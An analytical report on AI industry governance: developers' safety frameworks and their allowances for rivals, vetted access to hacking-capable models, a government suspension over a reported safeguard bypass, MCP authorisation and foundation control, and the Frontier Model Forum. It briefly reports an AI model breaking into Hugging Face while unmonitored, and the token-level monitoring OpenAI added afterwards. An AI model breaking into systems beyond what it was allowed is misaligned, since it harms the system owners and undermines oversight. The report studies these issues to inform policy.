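All three frameworks make some allowance for the conduct of rivals. In April 2025, OpenAI justified its clause on lowering safeguards by arguing that a rival's careless release would raise the risk to the public whatever OpenAI did, which would limit how much its own safeguards could achieve. Fortune reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. This fairly describes what the clause permits, but OpenAI would first have to confirm the rival's conduct rigorously and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

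The second condition may be weaker than it sounds. If, hypothetically, OpenAI and two other developers each blocked 90% of harmful requests and a fourth released a similar model that blocked 20%, OpenAI could reduce its figure to 25% and still be more protective than that rival. It would also have to judge that overall risk would not meaningfully increase, which is easier to argue once a more dangerous product is on sale.

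Ayobami found a provision similar to OpenAI's in a footnote to Anthropic's March 2025 policy, which came out two weeks before OpenAI's revision. He accepts that the provision is understandable under competition, but argues that developers should never have the discretion to abandon vital safeguards. Google treats rivals' safeguards as one factor among several. If similar models are already available with few protections, it considers the added risk from its own release likely to be low. It does not promise to announce any resulting adjustment or to remain stricter than the rival.

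Anthropic made the largest change. As of May 2025, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to release a model only if the model's abilities were far enough below the thresholds or the stronger safeguards were in place. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separated what Anthropic will do regardless of what other developers do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company says it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations on its own. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

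Anthropic still promises to delay development or release in two situations. Both concern models that can automate AI research:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of that kind, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

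Neither promise applies if several developers are close together and one of them is careless. Secrecy could also keep the promises from applying, because Anthropic needs strong evidence about every relevant competitor. The second promise is a form of conditional cooperation, which can sustain safeguards between rivals, but the condition is hard to meet when there are many rivals. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but it does not commit to doing so.

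The argument for the change is sound, though limited. In the example of the two developers, the one that adopted safeguards alone earned 1 while its rival earned 12, and a promise to accept that outcome is hard to believe. Version 3.0 also requires Anthropic to publish what it knows about its rivals if the industry's overall risk is high and Anthropic justifies going ahead partly because those rivals pose similar risks anyway. If that reasoning plays a major role, the board and the trust must approve the report.

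But Anthropic concedes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". It withdrew the pledge before a careless rival had tested it, so nobody knows whether the company would have kept it. Anthropic now also judges whether it has a lead and whether its rivals are careful, though it would lose money by pausing.

Developers also change their rules for reasons other than competition. In October 2024, Anthropic doubled the interval between full assessments from three months to six, saying that the shorter interval had led it to put frequency ahead of thoroughness. It also dropped two fixed figures, a rule to spend 1% of computing power on elicitation and a sixfold safety buffer, because research could quickly make them outdated. Those reasons are plausible, but outsiders would need fixed figures to compare one developer's tests with another's.

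Later revisions tightened some rules and loosened others. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the trust the power to request outside reviews. In July, the company stopped promising to show fully unredacted Risk Reports to all staff with regular clearance and promised instead to show them to at least 200 employees. The same revision required it to disclose every redaction in the public version.

### What would be lost if developers shared their rules?

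The best argument for single-company rules is that one company can act quickly. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI introduced monitoring that checks every token (a word or piece of a word) a model processes and aims to raise an alarm within 30 minutes. By 7 August, less than a month after the break-in, the company was applying it whenever Astra used tools. By comparison, the average internet standard in Simcoe's sample took more than two years.

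The new monitoring also shows how detailed a company's own rules can be. Constantin reports that it is now compulsory for reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on all models at least as capable as OpenAI's earlier Sol. It adds about 20% to the computing power needed, so the same amount of computing power allows about a sixth less training. A committee might have spent months arguing over that increase, especially if some members had less computing power to spare.

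A single company can also be stricter than its rivals would accept. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), OpenAI said it now trains its frontier models without live internet access and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use or from there to release. It also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor model, because it needed more time to meet its own standards. Such measures might never pass in a consortium if its rules replaced its members' own and the members least willing to accept delays could block stricter ones.

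Acting quickly did not prevent the original mistake, however. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because, according to its chief scientist, the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI both assessed the danger and decided whether it called for monitoring. A rival or an outside tester might have assessed the danger differently.

Critics of OpenAI's framework focus on how much it leaves to the company. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that it "isn't much of a commitment" because it doesn't specify how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. The review adds that the framework contains very little about the tests themselves, which readers have to look for in the reports that accompany each model. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi objects that the framework covers only specific, measurable dangers. A developer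 could therefore comply fully with such a framework and still miss a danger that nobody had listed. thezvi also objects that it relies on ordinary layers of safeguards even for very capable models.

Outsiders also depend on what each company chooses to publish. Ayobami notes that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 without a model card (a public summary of a model's abilities and limits), although it had committed to report such information. When one developer publishes late and another leaves out its methods, a customer or regulator can't tell whether a model that passed one company's tests is safer than a model that failed another's.

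If developers shared only their tests, they would keep most of the advantages of single-company rules. They could run the same hacking test with the same tools and elicitation effort, and publish the results in the same form. Each could still set a lower threshold than its rivals or respond more strictly when a model crossed it. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the planned authority would set standards for pre-release tests.

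Even with common tests, each company would still decide what counts as safe enough. Anthropic warns that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment "may be very different from another's". It recommends that third parties decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and which of those arguments are adequate.

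## Who decides who may use a restricted AI capability?

Each developer also decides which users it can trust with abilities that it considers too dangerous for the public, mainly hacking. A security team may have to build a working attack to find out whether a flaw is serious, and a criminal would build the same thing. If a developer refuses every such request, defenders get no help. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models. To address this, OpenAI and Anthropic each run their own scheme for giving vetted users access.

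### From refusal to approval

Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, a help page from mid-2026, divides the requests blocked by default into two kinds. Some work, such as writing ransomware, is almost always malicious, and Anthropic blocks it even for approved users. Other work, such as exploiting a known flaw, is "dual use", and Anthropic will lift the block for defenders it has verified.

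At OpenAI, a separate system screens requests, and the model itself may also refuse them. The lower access tier, Daybreak Blue, removed the screening from GPT-5.6 Sol, the main model when the tier opened. The higher tier, Daybreak Red, offers models trained to refuse less. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives results on an in-house set of advanced requests, such as getting around a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with normal safeguards and 2.0% under Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, a Red model, completed 95.0%. The test is a poor measure of Blue's value for the more ordinary defensive work it is meant for, but Blue offers almost nothing to a researcher who needs to build attacks.

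Applicants must prove who they are and why they want access. OpenAI began with automated identity checks in February 2026 and later added tiers for people willing to provide more proof, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, an organisation fills in a form, an outside firm called Persona verifies the business, and OpenAI then runs its own checks and decides on a tier. OpenAI considers identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", and warns that buying its products does not guarantee access. These criteria are so broad that an applicant would struggle to predict the decision.

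Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three tiers of access. Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware and confirming that a flaw is real. Red Team Access covers running authorised break-in tests and developing attacks. Specialized Access is for teams that test systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. A testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access with a single proof in its own name, such as an accreditation from CREST, an industry body, or a recent credit in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws.

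An earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* also lists grounds for refusal. Anthropic may turn down an organisation whose main business is not defence, or one whose identity it cannot confirm. It considers whether someone could divert the capability or compel the organisation to hand over access. It is also more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

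Anthropic and OpenAI both monitor the users they approve. Anthropic normally requires users to let it retain their data so that its staff can review automated warnings. It can end access at its discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. OpenAI can also end access at its discretion, and the terms in *Trusted Access for Cyber の申請*, the Japanese edition of its application form, allow it to do so without a refund. If misuse of a customer's credentials leads to claims by third parties, the customer must also cover OpenAI's costs, without the usual limit on liability. Permission protocols separately govern what an agent working for an approved user may do.

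OpenAI can also make an approval less useful without withdrawing it, by requiring a different one for newer models. Blue approval reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but researchers need Red approval to get fewer refusals on the newer GPT-6.2 Sol.

A refused applicant can keep using the ordinary models but has few ways to contest the decision. In August 2026, OpenAI said that verification "does not support retries or appeals". It now allows another attempt if its system offers one, but support staff cannot overturn or explain the result. Anthropic had an appeal form in mid-2026 and acknowledged that it would sometimes decline eligible applicants by mistake. It now tells refused applicants that they can reapply after seven days, preferably with stronger evidence. Neither company describes a way to appeal to anyone outside the company.

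That matters when the developer is at fault. In August, OpenAI corrected a technical problem in its verification process and removed access from the individual accounts affected. It apologised and invited the users to reapply, without guaranteeing approval. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), one user describes losing access after more than a month, reapplying as instructed and being found ineligible. The user's story is unverified, but it is consistent with OpenAI's description of what its support staff can do.

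### One model in two forms

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold for hacking, but the company has still restricted models because of their hacking ability. In April 2026 it limited Mythos Preview to a small group of organisations under Project Glasswing, so that they could search their products for flaws before attackers had similar tools (Bloomberg Law, *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks*, 2026). The nearly 50 launch partners included Apple, Amazon and Microsoft. Anthropic later invited another 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, including utilities and healthcare providers, and each had to meet its security requirements (Engadget, *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*).

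Anthropic chose partners whose code could cause a catastrophe if successfully attacked. It estimates that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This criterion selects for importance more than skill or honesty, so it favours large organisations and would exclude even an excellent independent researcher.

Anthropic then released the successor model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was available to the public but blocked dual-use hacking work, and Claude Mythos 5 went to vetted users with looser safeguards. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes another way to use Mythos, without direct access to it. A security product runs the model in the background and gives the customer only a finished result, such as a patch, and the customer cannot ask for an attack instead. A hospital could therefore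 benefit from Mythos without proving that it can be trusted with the model, but the product's maker still needs Anthropic's approval.

In October, Anthropic opened Mythos to everyone approved under its Cyber Verification Program. It moved Glasswing members into Specialized Access, the top tier, without a new review for current models. New applicants for that tier must show they are authorised to test critical systems and explain what they cannot do with Red Team Access.

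### How the US government intervened in 2026

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on access to new models before their release. According to *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Taft, agencies must develop classified tests of hacking ability and set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Developers may then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to trusted partners, and may choose those partners together with the government. According to another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the assessments may build on those that CAISI, the government's centre for AI testing, already carries out under voluntary agreements.

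Cooper, Cease and colleagues (2026) recount in *New AI Executive Order* that the White House abruptly pulled an earlier version of the order when technology executives had already gathered for the signing. That version reportedly gave the government 90 days, according to TechTarget's *What Trump's AI executive order means for CIOs*. The final order says it does not authorise compulsory licensing, but the government had other powers that this disclaimer did not cover.

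On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no specific details. Anthropic understood that the government believed it had learned of a way around the model's safeguards.

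The directive used export controls, which restrict who may receive a technology. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day (The Hacker News, *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls*, 2026). A group of American organisations had already regained access to Mythos 5 under a separate government approval (Mitchell, *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access*, 2026).

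The episode shows that a government can step in within hours, even when a company has its own vetting scheme. The intervention was crude, since an order about foreigners also cut off American defenders. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers to consider whether they need controls that establish users' nationality.

Anthropic also works with the American government to review every new application for Specialized Access. A European bank-transfer network that wants to test its defences at that level therefore depends on both a private American company and the American government.

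### One researcher, two developers

Suppose an independent researcher who looks for flaws in open-source software wants to use both companies' models, because one often finds flaws the other misses. She applies to each company as an individual.

| | OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Anthropic, Defense Access |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Government ID; she must be at least 18 | Original government photo ID, and possibly a live selfie |
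| Purpose | OpenAI may ask what defensive work she plans | A description of her security work |
| Account | Eligible paid plan, extra account security and an approved physical security key | Paid plan and multi-factor authentication, with stricter login rules from 15 December 2026 |
| Time to decide | Depends on the review | Target of two days |
| After a refusal | Another attempt only if the system offers one | May reapply after seven days |

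She must prove her identity twice and may have to explain her work twice. OpenAI also requires a security key. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that the company first told existing users to have one by 1 September. OpenAI later moved the deadline to 1 October. None of this is very burdensome, so lock-in is mild at the lower tier.

It becomes stronger if she wants to develop attacks. Both companies reserve that tier for organisations, so she would have to set up a firm. Anthropic would accept a recent CVE credit in the firm's name. Without such a credit or an accreditation, the firm would need to be at least a year old and have two certified testers, which rules out a one-person business. It would also need controls on its devices and network, as well as background checks. OpenAI would verify the business again and decide separately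 whether it qualified for Red.

The two schemes also differ on work for clients. Anthropic can approve a firm to run its model for a client if the client receives only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed. OpenAI excludes security services sold to clients from ordinary Daybreak access and directs firms that want to offer them to a separate partner programme. A firm with the higher tier at both companies could therefore be able to use only one company's models on a client's job.

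Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's published criteria give any weight to the other company's approval. Anthropic's approvals do not even carry over between accounts that one customer holds as separate organisations. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a user claims to have passed Anthropic's check instantly and then failed OpenAI's, although Persona had confirmed the user's identity. This is one person's unverified account, and the user suspected a bug. Even without a bug, two careful companies could reach different decisions about the same person, because they offer different capabilities and apply different criteria.

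As far as the published rules show, bans do not carry over between companies either. If Anthropic expelled the researcher for attacking a system without permission, she could apply to OpenAI the next day. Under OpenAI's terms for organisations, giving false information on the form is a serious breach of contract, but that helps only if the form asks about earlier expulsions. The companies might warn each other privately, but a user would have no way to know about the warning or correct it.

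### What would a shared scheme need?

Developers would first have to agree on what each tier permits. Defense Access loosens the safeguards on Anthropic's newest models, while Blue leaves them in place on some of OpenAI's, even though the two sound similar. If a credential were labeled only "approved defender", each company would interpret it differently.

Proof of skill would be easier for developers to share than proof of identity. Anthropic already accepts several credentials issued by outside bodies, including professional certificates in penetration testing and membership of FIRST, an international forum of incident-response teams. Another developer could accept the same credentials without any new institution. To share proof of identity, somebody would have to check the documents, vouch for the result and take the blame for mistakes.

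A shared list of users who have lost access would need to include the reason for each removal. OpenAI can remove an individual who no longer has a qualifying security key, and in August it removed people because of its own error. Neither kind of removal should count against a user elsewhere. A useful list would separate confirmed misuse from lapsed account requirements, and give the evidence and an expiry date for each entry. Competition law may limit how far rivals can agree to turn away the same customer.

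Privacy is a serious objection. The scheme would hold identity documents for people who know how to break into banks and power grids, along with descriptions of what they are working on. Thieves and foreign intelligence services would want these records. Each developer would also learn from them who its rivals' customers are. A credential could reduce the problem by confirming only the necessary facts, such as whether its holder works for an accredited testing firm, without passing on the documents. After the June directive, however, governments might insist that it also record nationality.

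A shared decision would also spread mistakes. Suppose two developers each wrongly refuse 5% of honest applicants, and their errors are unrelated. Both would then refuse only one honest applicant in 400. If they relied on a single decision with the same error rate, both would refuse one in 20. Under a shared decision, people affected by OpenAI's faulty verification process would have lost access to every participating developer's restricted models.

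Whether a uniform weakness makes a shared check riskier depends on how many models an attacker needs. Suppose each check also lets through 5% of impostors, and the errors of separate checks are unrelated. An impostor who tries both developers then has a 9.75% chance of getting into at least one, compared with 5% under a single shared check. The shared check is therefore safer if one model is enough for an attack. But those who pass it get every model, and a forged document that works once will work everywhere. With separate checks, only 0.25% of impostors would get into both developers' models. That advantage shrinks if both checks rely on the same documents, since one forgery could then fool both.

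Developers could avoid the worst of these problems by sharing evidence but making separate decisions. The researcher would prove her identity and qualifications once, and each company would judge whether they were enough for its own models. If one company banned her for confirmed misuse, the other would review her access again instead of automatically revoking it. She would still need a way to challenge the record before someone independent of the company that made it, because a false report would now reach every developer.

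## What changes when a company hands its protocol to a foundation?

If OpenAI and Anthropic shared evidence about the people they vet, neither would want the other to own the format of the records. Software companies often solve this problem by giving a specification to a foundation. Anthropic did so in December 2025 with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the common format for connecting AI models to outside tools and data. MCP is mainly a compatibility standard, but it also contains rules about what an AI application may access on a user's behalf, which makes it a useful test of how much control a company gives up when it hands over such rules.

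### How MCP handles authorisation

An MCP *server* is a program that offers a tool or a source of data, such as an office calendar. An MCP *client* is the part of an AI application that connects to it. MCP borrows its method of authorisation from OAuth, an established way of letting one program use an account on another without learning the password. Suppose an employee asks an AI assistant to move a meeting:

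1. The client contacts the calendar server, which refuses the request and sends back the address of a service that can grant access.
2. The client tells that service which application it belongs to.
3. The service opens a page in the employee's browser, where she logs in and approves certain permissions, such as reading and changing events.
4. The service gives the client an access token, a temporary digital pass.
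5. The client attaches the token to each request, and the server checks it before doing anything.

The second step is the hardest to secure. David Nalley, who chairs the board of the foundation that now hosts MCP, explains why in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (Nalley, 2026). In ordinary OAuth, developers register their application with a service in advance, which establishes some trust. MCP has to connect clients and servers that have had no previous contact, so an attacker can trick a user into granting access to the wrong program. Under one proposed remedy, each application would publish a description of itself at a web address, which would tie its name to whoever controls that address. This makes impersonation harder but doesn't prevent it, since an attacker can also control a web address. MCP's maintainers were also working on registries of trusted programs and on tests of whether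 software follows the protocol.

A token limits what the assistant can access, but not what it does with that access. If the employee has approved changes to her calendar, the assistant could use a valid token to delete every event in it. The permission rules of the company that built the application determine whether the assistant has to ask her first.

### From Anthropic to the Linux Foundation

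Anthropic released MCP in November 2024. By the time Anthropic transferred it to a foundation, ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot all used the protocol, and developers had created more than 10,000 servers, SD Times reported. Anthropic's rivals evidently did not need a foundation to own the protocol before they would use it.

The project also adopted formal rules before it changed owners. In July 2025, Model Context Protocol (2025) introduced a governance model that let anyone submit a Specification Enhancement Proposal, a written case for changing the protocol. According to the project, the model's hierarchy of maintainers reflected how people were already making decisions.

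On 9 December 2025, the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts many open-source projects, announced the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF). Anthropic contributed MCP, and OpenAI and the payments company Block each contributed a project (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025). OpenAI describes the AAIF as a "directed fund" of the Linux Foundation, meaning a pool of money with its own purpose and governing board rather than a wholly separate organisation.

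Seven weeks later, MCP gained its first official extension, MCP Apps, which lets a tool display dashboards and forms inside a conversation. OpenAI and Anthropic developed it together, drawing on OpenAI's existing software and a community project. Nalley, who has an obvious interest in the conclusion, says the move to a neutral foundation made this collaboration possible. OpenAI was using MCP well before the move, but the move plausibly helped, because a company may be willing to use a rival's protocol yet reluctant to contribute its own engineering to something the rival owns.

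Google donated its protocol much sooner. Agent2Agent lets AI agents find each other and hand over tasks, whereas MCP connects an agent to tools. Google introduced it in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation in June, according to AI Central's *Protocols in Production* (2026). By August, IBM had merged its competing protocol into Agent2Agent, so the industry didn't have to choose between two formats. The timing suggests that neutral ownership made the merger easier, but IBM may have joined simply because Google's protocol was ahead. In late October 2026, the Agentic AI Foundation's *Projects* page listed Agent2Agent as one of ten projects.

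### Who controls MCP now?

The table summarises the rules in force in early December 2026, drawn mainly from the Model Context Protocol project's governance document. *Core Maintainers* steer the specification, and two *Lead Maintainers* have the final say.

| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| How others may use the name | LF Projects, the Linux Foundation company that is MCP's legal home, through its trademark policies |
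| Which licence applies | Apache 2.0, a permissive open-source licence, is the default for code and specifications; Core Maintainers may approve another open licence as an exception |
| Who becomes a Core Maintainer | The Lead Maintainers, who can also remove Core Maintainers |
| Whether to change the specification | The Core Maintainers, though either Lead Maintainer can veto |
| Whether to change the governance rules | Two-thirds of the Core Maintainers, on a proposal that only a Lead Maintainer can make, with the approval of LF Projects |

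Changes to the security rules follow the same process as any other change to the specification. Someone who finds a flaw in MCP's authorisation can report it privately to the maintainers. If the fix requires new text, someone submits a proposal, and the Core Maintainers discuss and vote on it at a fortnightly meeting or, if it is small, on their shared chat server. After the "hard freeze" late in a release cycle, they must approve every change, according to the Model Context Protocol project's description of its roles. The governance document gives the AAIF's board no vote on the text and gives no one the power to make companies install the new version.

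Maintainers hold their positions as individuals, and no company has a reserved seat. The project says this is meant to stop any single organisation from capturing the protocol. But both Lead Maintainers, David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky (Builder Daily, *MCP expands maintainer team*, 2026), work for Anthropic, as do two of the six other Core Maintainers, Paul Carleton and Peter Alexander (Model Context Protocol, *January MCP Core Maintainer Update*). Clare Liguori, who joined in April 2026, works for Amazon Web Services (Model Context Protocol, 2026), and Nick Cooper works for OpenAI.

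According to those reports, which date from January to April 2026, Anthropic employs at least four of the eight people who decide what goes into MCP. Lead Maintainers count as members of the core group, so an amendment to the governance rules needs six votes out of eight. Anthropic's four could block any amendment if they voted together, though they could not pass one alone. The other Core Maintainers could not put an amendment to a vote, even one to end the Lead Maintainers' veto, without the support of one of the two Lead Maintainers.

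Far more people contribute to MCP than make decisions about it. A week after the transfer, the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation* (2025) page listed 12,167 contributors to the protocol from 2,438 organisations. A few maintainers normally make the decisions in a large open-source project, which keeps the specification coherent, so the number of contributors is a poor guide to who controls the text.

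None of this shows that Anthropic's employees vote as a bloc, and they have a good reason not to abuse their position. If they changed the protocol to favor their employer, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI could copy the text and continue it without them, and Anthropic's products might then lose their connection to thousands of tools. The Lead Maintainers are also expected to explain their reasoning in public. Still, the transfer changed who legally owns MCP much more than who makes its technical decisions.

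The rules have changed a little since. *Governance Succession and Amendment Procedures* (Soria Parra, 2025) proposed procedures for replacing a Lead Maintainer who leaves and for amending the governance rules. Without them, control would have depended on whether two people stayed in their jobs. Soria Parra submitted the proposal four days before the AAIF's launch, and the project adopted it. Delimarsky's promotion in April gave the project a second Lead Maintainer, and Soria Parra presented the changes as a way to add leadership capacity as the number of proposals grew.

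### What do paying members get?

Companies can use MCP and propose changes to it without joining the AAIF. Membership fees buy influence over the foundation itself, which chooses the projects it hosts and promotes.

| Level | Fee for an existing Linux Foundation member | Place on the governing board |
|---|---|---|
| Platinum, limited to eight companies | $350,000 | A guaranteed seat each |
| Gold | $200,000 | A shared seat, filled by election |
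| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, depending on number of employees | None listed |
| Associate, for approved non-profits, universities and government bodies | Free | None, and no vote |

These figures come from the Agentic AI Foundation's fee list in October 2026, when the Platinum level was closed to new members. Its eight places went to AWS, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to The Stack. Each company also has one representative on the Technical Committee, which reviews new projects. The committee records its meetings and lets anyone watch.

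The Agentic AI Foundation's governing board appears to hold the vote on its budget. In April 2026, the foundation's *Members* page listed influence over strategy, "budget" and the approval of new projects as benefits for Platinum companies, along with full voting rights on important decisions. The October list no longer mentions the budget, but Platinum companies keep their guaranteed seats, so the new wording alone is weak evidence that they lost any power.

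At least 28 Gold members joined during 2026. At the listed rate, they together pay $5.6 million, twice the $2.8 million the eight Platinum companies pay. Yet all the Gold members share one seat, which an executive from the online-shopping company Shopify took in January. A large bank that disagrees with the big AI and cloud companies about which projects to support can therefore argue its case but is unlikely to win a vote.

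Membership has nevertheless grown quickly. The foundation had 146 members in February 2026, 247 in August and 305 on 22 October, when the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) listed the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology among its new associates, which have no vote. The October announcement gave inconsistent figures for the increase, as EconoTimes' *Agentic AI Foundation Reaches 305 Members as Quarterly Counts Diverge* (2026) pointed out. Its summary reported 60 new members, but its breakdown added up to 58, which matches the rise from August.

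The board and the Technical Committee have also relaxed the conditions for new projects. Previously, a project had to be widely used in production and have maintainers from a range of organisations. Surtani (2026) argues that the newest projects could not meet these conditions, and describes a new "Sandbox" phase for promising early-stage projects. The change is reasonable for young software, but a project's place in the foundation no longer implies that several companies run it. In October, for example, the AAIF's page for Agent Skills, a format for giving agents reusable expertise, still directed developers to code in Anthropic's GitHub account.

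### Which switching costs disappear?

A foundation can reduce only some of the costs that cause lock-in. Suppose a company connects 40 internal tools to one supplier's AI model. A rival supplier supports the same protocol and would save the company $300,000 over three years, before switching costs. The company would have to spend $250,000 to retrain its engineers, rebuild some features and move its data to the rival's hosted service, leaving a net saving of $50,000.

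Now suppose that the first supplier owns the protocol, and that the company sees a 20% chance of a new licence that shuts the rival out. The company would then have to rewrite all 40 connections at $10,000 each, for a total of $400,000. The expected cost of that risk is $80,000, which is enough to change the decision.

| Cost of switching | The supplier owns the protocol | A foundation holds the protocol |
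|---|---|---|
| Retraining engineers | $80,000 | $80,000 |
| Rebuilding features that use the supplier's own extensions | $70,000 | $70,000 |
| Moving off the supplier's hosted service | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Expected cost of a licence change | $80,000 | $0 |
| Total | $330,000 | $250,000 |

If the supplier owns the protocol, switching costs the company $30,000 more than it saves, so the company stays even though it would prefer the rival. The possibility that the supplier will change the licence is enough to keep this customer, even if it never does. If a foundation holds the protocol, such a change becomes very unlikely, and the company can leave.

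The other three costs remain, and a supplier can increase them. If the company relied more on the supplier's own extensions and rebuilding those features cost $130,000 instead of $70,000, the total under a foundation would be $310,000 and the company would stay with the supplier after all. The version of MCP published on 28 July 2026 includes a framework for extensions, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes*. An extension that works with only one supplier's products ties its users to that supplier, but a dashboard built with MCP Apps can move between ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft's code editor because all three support that extension.

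Hosted services are a larger gap, because the foundation has no say over their price or how hard they are to leave. A company may use an open protocol but still rely on one supplier to run its servers, store its records and manage its employees' logins.

### What happened when one company kept control?

Three companies that owned popular open-source software have changed its licence, restricting the use of new versions mainly to stop competitors from selling products built on their free code. Each time, other companies responded with a *fork*, an independent continuation of the last version under the old licence.

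| Software | Licence change | Fork |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticsearch, a search engine | Elastic replaced an open-source licence with two restrictive ones in early 2021 | OpenSearch, which AWS started in 2021 |
| Terraform, a tool for managing cloud computing | HashiCorp adopted a licence in August 2023 that bars competing products | OpenTofu, which joined the Linux Foundation in September 2023 |
| Redis, a fast database | The company Redis replaced an open-source licence with two restrictive ones in March 2024 | Valkey, which the Linux Foundation launched the same month |

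Users who objected could keep the old version for free, because the companies could not withdraw a licence they had already granted. Moving to a fork was also fairly easy at first, since the code was almost identical. But an old version soon needs security fixes, and a fork is only useful if somebody provides them. AWS had enough engineers to maintain a search engine, and AWS, Google and Oracle all backed Valkey. A hospital or a small software firm could not have maintained a fork alone, so its ability to leave depended on large companies that had their own commercial reasons for leaving.

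Elastic offered an open-source licence again in 2024 and Redis did the same in 2025, although both kept the restrictive licences as alternatives. Competition from the forks is one likely reason, but the companies may also have decided that the restrictions had served their purpose or had lost them too much goodwill.

A fork does not guarantee shared control. AWS ran OpenSearch for about three years before transferring it to the Linux Foundation in 2024. Until then, users unhappy with one company's control could switch only to software that another company controlled.

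The three owners kept their trademarks, so the people who wanted to preserve the old terms had to find a new name and persuade users to follow them. When a foundation holds the trademark, its main protection is that a company that wants to change the terms has to leave, while users can stay. Anthropic could still build a closed product from MCP's text, because the Apache licence lets anyone do so, but it would have to market the product under another name while the open version continued as MCP.

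That protection works less well for a safety rule. A developer that forks MCP loses access to other people's tools, but it loses no such access if it drops the most expensive test from its own copy of a safety standard. Losing the standard's name would hurt it only if customers or regulators insisted on the name, for instance by requiring certificates based on the assessment criteria planned by the Appia Foundation, which the Linux Foundation (2026) launched in June.

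## What have AI safety consortia produced so far?

The Appia Foundation has not yet written its criteria, so most of the evidence on AI safety consortia comes from older bodies. The Frontier Model Forum is the one closest to the frontier developers. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, named the same six members in his testimony to Congress, *The AI Security Landscape* (2026).

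### What the Forum can require

The Frontier Model Forum's member companies fund it and oversee it through a board of their own representatives, according to the Forum's *Our mission*. Each member appoints one director, according to a copy of the Forum's first tax return on Siviq, a website that republishes American tax filings. Members paid $2 million in fees in the year to June 2024. The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) gives revenue of $3 million for the following year, or $500,000 from each company if all six paid equally. The $3 million is about as much as the eight Platinum companies together pay the Agentic AI Foundation.

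Most of the directors work on policy or public affairs. Anthropic's, for example, is its head of global affairs, and OpenAI's is its head of national security policy. When the founders announced the Forum, they also promised an advisory board with "a diversity of backgrounds and perspectives", according to the Forum's *Our purpose*. The Forum's current description of its governance mentions only the members' board.

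To join the Frontier Model Forum, a company must be able to develop or deploy frontier models at scale. The Forum defines these as general-purpose models that outperform everything that has been in wide use for at least a year. A 2024 version of its *Membership* page also requires a member to acknowledge publicly that such models pose risks, publish its guidelines for managing those risks, and support outside testing. The member must show that its safety reviews "may lead to the delay or suspension" of a release. It must also take part in the Forum's activities and fund them for at least three years.

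These conditions could keep out a developer with no safety process. But they set no capability threshold, do not require members to follow the Forum's recommendations, and set no penalty for a member that stops meeting them.

### Has its advice changed what members do?

By September 2026, the Frontier Model Forum had published 18 issue briefs and five technical reports, according to its *Publications* list. They cover subjects such as security, thresholds, safeguards and third-party assessment. One brief from March 2025 proposes sorting the results of biological safety tests into three tiers. Some would be public, some would go only to trusted experts, and some would stay with the developer. Restricting access makes sense because a detailed account of what a model knows about viruses could help someone who wants to cause harm.

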